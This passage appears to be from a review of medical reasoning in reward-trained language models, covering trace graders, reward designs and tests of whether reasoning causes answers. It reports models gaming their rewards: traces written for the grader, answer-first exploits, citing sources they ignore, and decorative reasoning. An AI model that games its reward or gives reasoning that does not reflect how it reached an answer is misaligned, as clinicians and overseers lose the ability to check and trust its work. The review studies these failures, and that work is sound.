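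Some omissions are easier to detect, though. The model caught most of the narrowed lists of diagnoses, perhaps because the remaining text sounds too certain about a single disease. But it missed a third of the replaced medical facts, even though these are explicit false statements. Recognising them requires medical knowledge that a model with 8 billion parameters may lack.

Training on examples of an error can help models detect it even when the PRMScore barely changes. Zheng and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of data, with and without traces that were missing a safety check. Including these traces raised detection of that error by 20 percentage points, but raised the PRMScore by only 0.6. Including traces with missing prerequisites raised detection of missing prerequisites by 7 percentage points and left the PRMScore unchanged.

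A judge given an expert rationale has the opposite strengths. It can detect that the trace about the pregnant woman omits the kidneys, but it has no basis for penalising the false claim about kidney tissue. Using both kinds of grader would catch more errors than using either alone, but experts would have to write a rationale for every question.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

A grader that finds planted errors may miss those a trained model makes itself. One reason is that a planted error often conflicts with the steps around it, which someone wrote with the correct reasoning in mind. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps tend to follow from it, so the whole trace can read smoothly.

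Training also changes which errors remain, because answer-only rewards don't penalize errors that leave the answer unchanged. MedPRMBench includes 700 traces with inserted errors of this kind. On these, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.4% to 72.8%, and the average drop for nine leading models was 1.5 points. That drop is reassuringly small, but Zheng and colleagues also selected these traces for hard questions and low severity scores, so it can't be attributed to the correct answer alone.

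Two further experiments suggest that the trained model relies heavily on the wording of the inserted errors. In the first, Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the traces unchanged. The model gave 97% of the steps the same label as before, and the figure was also 97% for steps that were wrong because they ignored the patient's circumstances. The AFP result, however, is an error only because it does not appear in the case, and a grader whose labels depend so little on the case cannot reliably check for that. In the second experiment, a simple classifier based on word frequencies was given single steps without the question or the rest of the trace. It still reached a PRMScore of 67.6% on a matched set of steps, so many of the errors can be detected from wording alone. Traces usually restate much of the case, so the trained model may also be finding contradictions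 between steps. Zheng and colleagues note that the classifier's result does not show which features their own model uses.

The project did find natural errors, because the physicians also reviewed the supposedly correct traces. For questions without a published explanation, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 had written the reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the traces with correct answers. Physicians found errors in 5.3% of the reviews of these traces. This figure is close to an estimate of U and lower than any value in the earlier studies. It probably understates the error rate in the raw traces, because the physicians read a condensed version built from claims that at least two of three models had extracted from the original. An error in a side remark could easily have been lost.

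The physicians found errors more often (17.7%) in the reasoning from MedCaseReasoning, a dataset based on published case reports. Zheng and colleagues call this reasoning expert-written, but Zhou and colleagues say a language model generated it, so its error rate is a poor benchmark for human reliability.

Zheng and colleagues corrected these natural errors before building the final test, so it measures only the detection of inserted errors. They kept the original annotations in the public release and propose a physician-labelled set of natural errors as a next step.

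### Graders tested on answers

Developers often test medical reward models by checking whether they help select correct answers. They usually sample many traces for a question, have the reward model score them, and choose the answer by a vote among the higher-scoring traces. Some also use the scores as rewards in training.

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grader of this kind called Med-TIV. It searches PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks for evidence about a trace, and can search again after reading the results. It then writes a critique and a verdict on whether the trace contains any error. A small general model scored 61.0% on MedQA with a single trace per question. With 32 sampled traces per question, a majority vote raised accuracy to 66.4%, and a majority vote among only the traces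 Med-TIV accepted raised it to 75.3%. In separate comparisons, the search tool added only about one percentage point.

A gain in accuracy does not show that Med-TIV recognises sound reasoning, because a grader that ignored the reasoning and only predicted which answers were right could produce the same gain. That grader would also accept every trace that reached the right answer through a false claim, and those are the traces that matter for U.

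Med-TIV's training has the same weakness as the training of the medical models it grades. Its reward depends on whether the verdict matches a label for the whole trace and whether the output has the right format. A false critique with the right verdict still earns the full reward, so a clinician has no particular reason to trust the explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe the labels, which came from the Med-PRM dataset, as human-annotated. But Zheng and colleagues report that Med-PRM's step labels came from a language model that consulted retrieved medical documents.

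### When an automated score can replace a physician's

An automated score can reasonably replace a physician's for comparing the completeness of different models' explanations, provided that experts wrote the rationales and graded a sample. It can also help detect errors such as altered numbers, which the trained model rarely missed. In both cases, the evidence applies only to the task on which the grader was checked.

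Judge models that agree with physicians on one task often don't agree as well on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared judge models' scores with physicians' scores on several sets of cases. Google's Gemma-3-12B came within 10% of the physicians' score on 69% of cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients, but on only 17% of cases about managing patients. Adding scored examples to the prompt, or optimising the prompt automatically, did not consistently improve the judges. Only fine-tuning on physician-scored examples consistently made them agree with physicians as closely as physicians agree with each other. The paper recommends publishing the agreement between judges and physicians alongside the agreement among physicians.

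Graduate students, not physicians, checked the step labels for *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, so a grader that matches those labels may still miss a wrong claim about a drug. The students also started from labels proposed by a GPT model, which may have made them less likely to notice errors the model had missed.

No automated grader here can yet measure U reliably for a reward-trained medical model. The model trained on MedPRMBench flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of the altered traces and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the unaltered ones. If U were 20%, a grader with those rates would flag 0.20 × 92.3% + 0.80 × 2.0%, or about 20% of the correct answers, which is correct. But if each unsound trace had a single missing prerequisite, the detection rate would be 53.4% and the grader would flag about 12%.

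GPT-5.4 errs in the opposite direction, flagging about 26% of the correct steps in the altered traces. If it did the same in sound traces, and its false alarms were independent, it would flag at least one step in 97% of sound 12-step traces. The real figure is probably lower, because false alarms cluster and an inserted error can make neighbouring steps look wrong. Even so, counting every trace with a flag as unsound would greatly overestimate U.

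Checking a grader properly requires physicians to label more natural traces behind correct answers than studies usually collect. If U is 20%, a sample of 100 correct answers, the number in the PULSE study, would contain about 20 unsound traces. A grader that caught 16 of the 20 would have a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take roughly 300 correct answers, or 35 hours of one physician's time at seven minutes each.

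## Training experiments that change the reward

Grading a finished model cannot show why its reasoning is unsound, because the fault could lie in the reward, the base model, the training questions or the reasoning traces it was first trained to imitate. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers have to train the same model on the same questions at least twice, once with a reward for the answer only and once with a reward that also covers the reasoning. Few medical experiments have done this, and even fewer had clinicians grade the reasoning.

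### A reward for supported claims

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, to search clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and PubMed abstracts before answering medical exam questions. After searching, the model writes a short evidence summary, in which every sentence should cite a numbered search result, and then gives its answer. The researchers graded the summary because it is the part a clinician would check.

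They first fine-tuned the model on 38,000 worked examples, keeping only those with a correct answer and well-supported claims. From that starting point they ran GRPO on another 12,000 questions with different rewards. The answer-only reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full reward was

R = (correct × gate) + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × searches

A small language model estimates how likely it is that the cited passages support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, "support" is the average of these scores; otherwise it is −0.5. The gate is 1 when support is positive and 0 otherwise, so a response with even one unsupported claim gets no credit for a correct answer. "Relevance" is the share of searches that found something relevant, and "searches" is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

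Suppose three responses each make two relevant searches, and well-supported claims score 0.9 on average.

| Response | Answer-only reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 1 | 1.63 |
| Correct, one claim unsupported | 1 | −0.08 |
| Wrong, every claim supported | 0 | 0.63 |

Training with the full reward did not make the model less accurate, even though this reward scores a well-supported wrong answer higher than a correct answer with one unsupported claim.

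| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Then answer-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Then full reward without support term or gate | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| Then full reward without gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Accuracy is the average over four sets of exam questions. The other two columns cover 800 of those questions. A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged that the cited passages do not support it. The evidence score is an F1 score for the overlap between the model's claims and a list that three physicians wrote for each question. GPT-5.5 matched the claims to the list.

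The third row and the last give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the support term and the gate. Adding these cut unsupported claims from 28.5% to 4.7% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Chen, Zhang and Cai found the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model, where the rate of unsupported claims was 15.2% after fine-tuning, 30.5% with the answer-only reward and 4.3% with the full reward.

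They also varied the weight on support. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the evidence score from 58.7 to 82.6 and accuracy from 74.56% to 75.12%. The accuracy gain is about the size of the variation between repeated training runs, so it suggests only that better evidence did not make the answers less accurate. At a weight of 1.0, the evidence score rose further, to 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.05%. The researchers attribute the fall to hedging, although they report no count of hedged statements.

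An unsupported claim can still be true. In one example, a 62-year-old man has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years ago. The answer-only model correctly recommends metformin with empagliflozin, but only one of its three supporting claims cites a search result. One uncited claim, that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, is false. The reduction was 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The other uncited claim, about how poor a patient's kidney function can be before the drug is unsuitable, is roughly right. Both count as unsupported, and a clinician would have to look up both to find out which one was wrong.

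### What the physicians graded in MedAgent-R1

GPT-5.5, not clinicians, produced the scores behind the study's overall quality measure, the Holistic Reliability Score (HRS). It rated each response from 0 to 5 on medical correctness, relevance, factual support, internal consistency and avoiding overclaiming, and HRS is the average of the five ratings. This average can hide a fall in factual support. Answer-only training lowered factual support from 3.25 to 2.82 but raised HRS from 3.42 to 3.65, because gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the fall.

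In a separate evaluation, three board-certified physicians, blinded to which model had written each response, rated 200 examples on a five-point scale. The model trained with the full reward averaged 4.32 for how well the cited evidence supported its claims, compared with 2.87 for the answer-only model. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.72. This is the strongest clinician evidence so far that changing the reward changes a medical model's reasoning.

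The same physicians also rated clinical accuracy and safety, and flagged factual and logical errors. Chen, Zhang and Cai report how well the physicians agreed on accuracy and safety, but not the scores or the number of errors. They also do not separate correct from incorrect answers, so readers cannot calculate U, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning. The ratings show that the full reward produced better evidence summaries than the answer-only reward. But the physicians did not rate the model from before reinforcement learning, so the ratings cannot show whether answer-only training made the summaries worse.

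Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims, 150 from each model. They agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them (kappa 0.82) and judged 29.9% of the answer-only model's claims and 5.2% of the other model's to be unsupported. These unsupported rates are suspiciously close to the automated ones, given that the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged and left out claims with no citation. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 150. The exact values therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between the models is large enough that some error in them would not eliminate it.

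The researchers' "faithfulness" score measures whether sources support the claims, so a model could score well by settling on an answer from memory and then finding good sources for it. To test for this, the researchers replaced the search results with passages retrieved for unrelated questions. Accuracy was then 58.5% for the model trained with the full reward and 69.4% for the answer-only model. The answer-only model evidently relied much less on the documents it cited. From an auditor's point of view this is a serious defect, although it also made the model less vulnerable to a bad search.

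### A reward for the layout of the reasoning

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, compared ordinary GRPO with a method they call Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on MedQA questions. The GRPO reward covered the correct answer and a general format. They describe CRPO as also rewarding faithfulness, by which they mean medical accuracy, and comprehensiveness. The formula is more modest:

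R = 10 × correct + layout + 0.5 × consistency

A response earns 1 point for layout if it puts its reasoning and conclusion in separate sections and divides the reasoning into intuitive and analytical parts, and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning. "Consistency" is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages drifting into another language. The reward has no term for whether medical claims are true or whether a necessary step is missing. A trace could earn all 12 points while recommending nitrofurantoin on the false claim that it "reaches high levels in kidney tissue".

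The traces nevertheless changed a good deal. These are the results on MedQA, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Training | Accuracy | Accurate claims per response | Hallucinations per response | Hallucinations per 100 accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 | 11 |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 | 18 |
| CRPO | 52.4% | 9.28 | 1.06 | 11 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 | 7 |
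| Imitation, then CRPO | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 | 6 |

In the last two rows, the model first learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. A hallucination here is a claim that the case or accepted medicine does not support.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more accurate but increased the number of hallucinations by about three-quarters. CRPO produced slightly fewer hallucinations than GRPO, but still well above the untrained model's level. The ratio of hallucinations to accurate claims, though, returned to the untrained model's level with CRPO. Results on two other exam sets follow the same pattern. On MedMCQA, for example, hallucinations per response were 0.40 before training, 0.85 after GRPO and 0.64 after CRPO.

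It is unknown whether a clinician would see the same changes, because two language models, GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did all the counting. Gu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. When used as judges, models as small as Llama-3.1-8B have rated medical explanations far too highly. A clear layout may also help a judge find claims to count without improving the reasoning.

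The template could also explain some of the rise from 0.69 to 1.21, since the untrained model used CRPO's template, while the published example from GRPO uses a plainer one. For the models that imitated DeepSeek-R1, there are no figures from before reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell whether GRPO made those traces worse or failed to improve them.

### A reward for matching a reference argument

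Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, built a reward that looks at the medical content. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation for each training question, and the researchers kept those that reached the correct answer. Other language models converted each explanation into a graph of linked medical concepts, which the researchers trimmed to the links leading to the answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward

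R = 0.6 × correct + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.1 × format

reasoning = 0.5 × concepts + 0.3 × links + 0.2 × chain

To compute the reasoning score, a language model extracts a graph from the new trace. "Concepts" measures how closely the trace covers the concepts in the reference graph. "Links" is the share of the reference links that the trace contains, and "chain" is the share that form one connected piece.

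For the pregnant woman with burning on urination, the reference graph might link the absence of fever to a low chance of kidney infection, and that low chance to the choice of nitrofurantoin. A trace that left out kidney infection would lose reward, which is useful because step-by-step graders catch omissions less often than any other error. But all three parts of the score measure how much of the reference the trace includes, so adding a false claim about kidney tissue would not lower the score. A correct answer in the right format earns 0.7 even if none of the reasoning matches the reference, compared with 0.4 for a wrong answer with perfect reasoning.

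The study includes a rare comparison of reasoning traces from correct responses only. Three language models scored 2,000 correct responses from each of five medical models, giving up to 2 points each for logical coherence, factual accuracy, grounding in the case, clarity and use of the available information. MedCEG scored highest, with 8.64 out of 10, and the next best model scored 7.89. Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed with a reward only for the correct letter. It came last, with only 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence, although its accuracy on MedQA is the same as MedCEG's, 75.41%.

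In one published example, AlphaMed correctly diagnoses a man in his twenties whose hands swell and wrinkle in water with aquagenic syringeal acrokeratoderma, a rare skin condition that involves the sweat ducts. A human expert gave the trace full marks for sticking to the case but zero for logical coherence, because it names the diagnosis in its third step and compares the options only later. That resembles the answer-first exploit in Med-RLVR. The expert also gave zero for factual accuracy, because the trace treats the condition as separate from aquagenic keratoderma when it is a variant of it. The accuracy score seems harsh, since the exam question lists the two as competing options.

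Human experts, whose profession the paper does not specify, rescored 100 responses from each model. On average, 73.6% of the automated scores were within half a point of the experts' scores. This agreement partly supports the ranking, but Mu and colleagues report average quality rather than the share of traces that contain an error, so their results do not give a value for U.

The gap between MedCEG and AlphaMed also does not isolate the reward's effect. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their training data differed and only MedCEG was first trained to imitate written reasoning. Mu and colleagues trained a version of MedCEG without the reasoning reward, which would have made a fair comparison, but they report only its accuracy, which was slightly higher than before reinforcement learning.

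### A reward for asking the right questions

Reasoning in a hospital also includes deciding what to find out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on three simulated tasks: reviewing medication refills, working up acute symptoms and adjusting doses. The model starts with an incomplete case, requests findings one at a time and then commits to an action. Because the simulator contains the patient's true condition, a program can score the action exactly and calculate the best sequence of questions.

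Researchers compared outcome-only GRPO with two other versions. One gives extra credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the other separates gathering information from the final decision. In one simulated case of high-risk abdominal pain, the ideal strategy gathers four findings before emergency treatment. The outcome-only model made its decision after one. The model with credit for useful questions made four requests and the third model made eight, and both chose the correct treatment. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often each pattern occurred.

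Across three training runs on the acute work-up task, giving credit for useful questions raised the average score on new cases and avoided the failures on high-risk patients seen in some outcome-only runs. The evidence on high-risk patients is limited because the test set for this task contains only two of them. The third version did best on these two cases at one point in training but lost that advantage by the end, and it also asked too many questions about mild cases.

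Murphy and Saenz applied reinforcement learning to a model that already gathered information carefully. Average reward rose because the model asked fewer questions, while performance on high-risk cases declined. This result bears directly on whether outcome rewards can make a model worse, but their "outcome-only" reward penalizes each question and so directly encourages brevity. The answer-only rewards used for exam questions neither encourage nor discourage it.

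This experiment tested the model's actions and did not grade its written reasoning. The result still matters to a clinician reading a trace, because a model that asks one question and stops can write an accurate account of the one finding it has. Braitsch and colleagues saw a similar problem in models diagnosing blood cancers.

### A reward from a case-specific checklist

The largest physician study in this group comes from Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*. They took real hospital records and cut each one at some point during the patient's stay. The model sees only what came before the cut. A second language model, which can also read what happened next, writes a question, a reference answer and a checklist for that patient. Each item on the checklist carries between −10 and +10 points, and the main reward is

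R = points for all items met / total of the positive points, limited to between 0 and 1

Unlike MedCEG's reward, this one can penalise a false claim if the checklist includes it. A checklist for the pregnant woman might give 10 points for nitrofurantoin, 6 for considering kidney infection, 4 for avoiding ciprofloxacin and −8 for claiming that nitrofurantoin treats kidney tissue. An answer that earns all 20 points but makes the false claim scores (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6, while a short, accurate answer that only names the drug scores 10/20 = 0.5. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, and there is no penalty for a false statement that is not on the checklist.

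The resulting model, CLR-voyance-8B, started from Qwen3-8B and wrote about 8,300 characters per response, against 3,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues attribute the extra length to the reward, which encourages the model to list every clinical step. On their own test, CLR-voyance-8B scored 84.9%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's score only to 78.0%, and the rest of the gain came from merging the trained model's weights with the original's.

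Four board-certified physicians then compared pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. The two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases, and the two family doctors judged cases involving obesity. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred CLR-voyance-8B, with 95% intervals.

| Compared with | Spine cases | Obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% (78–91%) | 48.0% (41–55%) |
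| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 94.2% (88–97%) | 82.2% (76–87%) |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 89.5% (82–94%) | 62.7% (56–69%) |

The surgeons strongly preferred the new model to GPT-5, while the family doctors were evenly split. Their comments suggest that length was part of the reason. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, and one equated missing something with "medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and objected to long lists of tests that a clinic could not afford. A response nearly three times as long as the other is also easy to recognise, which weakens the blinding.

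A preference does not show that the reasoning was sound. The same physicians reported that the model sometimes ignored drugs the patient was already taking when it proposed new ones, which is particularly dangerous with opioids. It also read acute heart problems into some cases and recommended aggressive treatment for them. The physicians noted contaminated patient information in 16 of the obesity cases.

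The physicians also reviewed the checklists for 230 cases from 101 patients. They judged 89% of the items relevant, with a kappa of 0.70 between raters. They then used the checklists to grade the model's responses, and the automated judge's grades matched theirs on 76.7% of items. The kappa was only 0.42, because about 60% agreement would be expected by chance. Nagar and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but 0.42 is moderate on the scale they cite.

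CLR-voyance reports no training runs that used an answer-only reward. In the comparison with Qwen3-8B, physicians preferred the model that had gone through checklist training and merging, but the study cannot separate the effects of these two steps. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained with rewards for correct answers, but it differs from CLR-voyance in its training data and task as well as its reward, so its poor results are weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

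### Traces written for the grader

A model trained against an automated grader may learn to produce what the grader scores highly instead of learning to reason. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero for this reason. The best safeguard is to evaluate the traces with a person or system that was not involved in producing the reward.

| Study | Answer-only run for comparison | Who or what graded the result |
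|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and Cai | Yes | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; three blinded physicians for 200 examples; two physicians for 300 claims |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Mu and colleagues | Accuracy only | Three language models; human experts for 500 responses |
| Murphy and Saenz | Yes | A program that scored actions |
| Nagar and colleagues | No | The judge used in training; four physicians |

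MedAgent-R1 provides the strongest evidence among these experiments. Its evaluation did not use the small model that computed the support score in training, and assessments by two larger models and the physicians all showed a wide gap between the models trained with different rewards. The researchers also checked for obvious ways of gaming the score. Vague claims are easier to support, but the model trained with the full reward named slightly more specific medical terms per sentence than the answer-only model (2.3 versus 2.1). Its wording was somewhat closer to its sources, but it did not just copy them. Still, the support score missed about 16% of unsupported claims in a validation test, and it cannot detect a missing caveat. A model could therefore score well by citing only safe, well-documented facts and leaving out the difficult part of the decision.

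The objection is stronger against CLR-voyance's test score, because the same judging process produced both the reward and the score. The judge put the model seven points ahead of GPT-5, but the family doctors had no preference between the two on obesity cases. For MedCEG, the main text lists GPT-5 among the three judges, while an appendix lists Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. If Gemini was a judge, it scored traces from a model trained to match explanations Gemini had written.

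Rewards that involve no language model can also go wrong. In the dosing task, Murphy and Saenz found that too much credit for informative questions led the model to ask too many of them, and too little led it to ask too few.

### Whether answer-only training makes traces worse

In the two experiments that measured written reasoning before and after answer-only training, the reasoning got worse by at least some measures. In MedAgent-R1, the share of unsupported claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The answer-only model also did worse than the original Qwen2.5-7B, which had a rate of 17.7% but was given search results at the start instead of running its own searches. In Clinical-R1, hallucinations rose from 0.69 to 1.21 per response.

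The answer-only version of MedAgent-R1 gave weaker evidence for its text than its starting point did, but GPT-5.5 rated it higher for medical correctness (4.38 against 3.78) and internal consistency (4.20 against 3.42). This is awkward for a supervising clinician, who has less reason to check the sources when an explanation is coherent.

Language models made all of these before-and-after measurements. Physicians compared the two rewards in MedAgent-R1, but no physician graded the same medical model before and after answer-only training. The causal evidence that adding a reward for supported claims helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaving it out does harm. This evidence also comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

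The harm is probably not inevitable either. Chen, Zhang and Cai gave the 8-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1 the same search results as other models and found that 15.8% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from. HuatuoGPT-o1 had imitated GPT-4o's reasoning before its reward training, which may explain the improvement. It also did not learn to search during that training, so it could not have learned to retrieve documents and then ignore them.

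## Tests of whether the trace produced the answer

A physician can approve a trace that had no influence on the answer. Researchers test for influence by changing something and checking whether the answer changes, much as Chen, Zhang and Cai did when they gave MedAgent-R1 irrelevant search results.

Researchers commonly use four tests. For the question about the pregnant woman with burning on urination, they could cut the trace off after its first sentence and make the model answer at once. They could add a line to the question claiming that doxycycline is correct, then see whether the model follows it and whether the trace mentions it. They could remove nitrofurantoin from the answer options. Or they could begin the trace with "I think the answer is doxycycline" and let the model continue. Clinicians have only a small role in these studies, and they mostly check the altered questions rather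 than grade traces.

### Cutting the trace short

A Stanford group developed a measure based on the first test. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, call it Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They take a trace of T tokens, keep only the first k, and force the model to answer. The probability that it gives its original final answer at that point is p_k, and the probability with the whole trace is p_T. Then

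CIR = (1/T) × sum over k = 1 to T of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the final answer or anything else. If m is the average of p_k and p_T,

JS = ½ [p_k ln(p_k/m) + (1 − p_k) ln((1 − p_k)/(1 − m))] + ½ [p_T ln(p_T/m) + (1 − p_T) ln((1 − p_T)/(1 − m))]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence runs from 0 to about 0.69.

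Suppose a model gives nitrofurantoin a probability of 0.95 before it writes any reasoning, and the probability stays there throughout. Every term is then close to zero, and so is the CIR. The trace may be medically excellent, but the model would have chosen the same drug without it.

Now suppose that the probability is 0.25 after the opening sentences and 0.95 after the full trace. The average m is 0.60, and that prefix contributes about 0.29 nats. Here is the whole calculation with five evenly spaced cuts instead of one at every token:

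| Share of trace kept | Probability of nitrofurantoin | Divergence from full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 |

The average is about 0.14. Most of the change happens between 40% and 80% of the way through, so a researcher would look there for the step that settled the answer.

A model that gives its answer in the first sentence will score close to zero, because nearly every prefix already contains the answer. The measure should therefore detect the exploit that Zhang and colleagues saw in Med-RLVR, but it does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. If the false claim about kidney tissue raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.95, it would add as much to the score as a true statement with the same effect.

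### Whether a reader could reach the answer from the trace

The second Stanford measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader who has the trace can do without the question, not how the model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues first delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace. A second model, the verifier (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments), then answers twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

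Suppose a trace contains only "the usual first choice is safe here, so it is the best option". Without the question, the verifier would have to guess the answer. A trace that describes a bladder infection in the second trimester, rules out kidney infection and rejects ciprofloxacin and doxycycline would probably lead the verifier to nitrofurantoin with or without the question.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is a lenient test, since a trace can pass without including every necessary step. As the formula is written, the verifier's two answers only have to match each other, so both could name the wrong drug. A trace with the false kidney claim could also pass. A low SR is good evidence that a trace is too vague to check, but a high SR does not replace a physician's grading.

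### What answer-only training did to both measures

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can mark. The tasks included geometry, small sudoku puzzles and instructions for rearranging a matrix, but none were medical. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

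Tasks with a low CIR or SR before training rarely improved, and the correlation between initial and final SR was 0.62. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in CIR. CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Accuracy gains in AlphaMed's pilot were far smaller, but Yu and colleagues did not test that model, and the pattern may not carry over to medicine.

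A second set of models was trained to answer directly, without reasoning, to find out why the measures fell. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the reasoning models, and on average slightly better. On tasks where either measure was high, the reasoning models scored 18 points higher. The simplest explanation is that the models did not need written reasoning for the first group of tasks, so the reward did little to shape that reasoning.

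Many medical exam questions may need only recall. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate these from questions that need several steps of reasoning. It put 32.8% of the questions from 11 biomedical test sets in the reasoning group. The classifier agreed with medical experts about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with the original labels.

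Yu and colleagues found two ways to repair the reasoning. For eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on a few worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then ran the same answer-only training as before. These are the approximate results at the end:

| Traces imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
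| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

With enough examples, accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. On the matrix task, a model that had imitated 64 traces wrote out each intermediate matrix, whereas without those traces its reasoning had shrunk to a general plan.

The other repair needed no worked examples. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either one generally improved both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. Because a model might learn to pass the SR test by copying the question into its trace, they also scored the traces with any paraphrase of the question removed, and the gains remained. Neither addition rewards true statements, so a medical version would also need something like MedAgent-R1's check that sources support the claims.

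### Cuts and edits in medical models

The medical evidence is mixed on whether HuatuoGPT-o1 relies on its reasoning. The Stanford results suggest it might, because it also imitated worked traces before its reward training. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, including the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 and a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

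In one test, Xu and colleagues kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a trace's steps and asked the model to continue. Both models returned to their original answer after at least one of the three cuts on 93% of questions. The researchers call this early commitment, but the figure probably overstates it, because the model could rewrite the missing reasoning and had to repeat its answer after only one of the cuts. A model that used its trace to reach its answer could also score 93%, since the smallest cut left three-quarters of the steps in place.

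Forcing an immediate answer, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids the first problem. *MamaReason* (2026) distinguishes between forcing an answer from a partial trace and reading the diagnosis already stated in it. The second method shows when a diagnosis first appeared in the text, but the model may have reached it much earlier.

Xu and colleagues also deleted steps, changed numbers, swapped neighbouring steps and inserted irrelevant sentences. Averaged across these edits and the 50% cut, accuracy stayed at 60% for the DeepSeek model and went from 55% to 56% for HuatuoGPT-o1. But the whole question was still in the prompt, so a model could solve the problem again without using the damaged trace. The nine open models without special reasoning training typically had about the same accuracy whether they were prompted for a chain of thought or answered directly.

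Edits to the question tell us more. The researchers changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition or negated a finding, and then had the model start afresh. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 correctly chose acetazolamide. When "acute" became "chronic", its new trace still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer. This is how often each outcome occurred for the two reasoning models:

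| After the edit | HuatuoGPT-o1 | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the change, same answer | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Trace mentions the change, new answer | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Trace does not mention it, same answer | 79.5% | 50.9% |
| Trace does not mention it, new answer | 16.2% | 35.8% |

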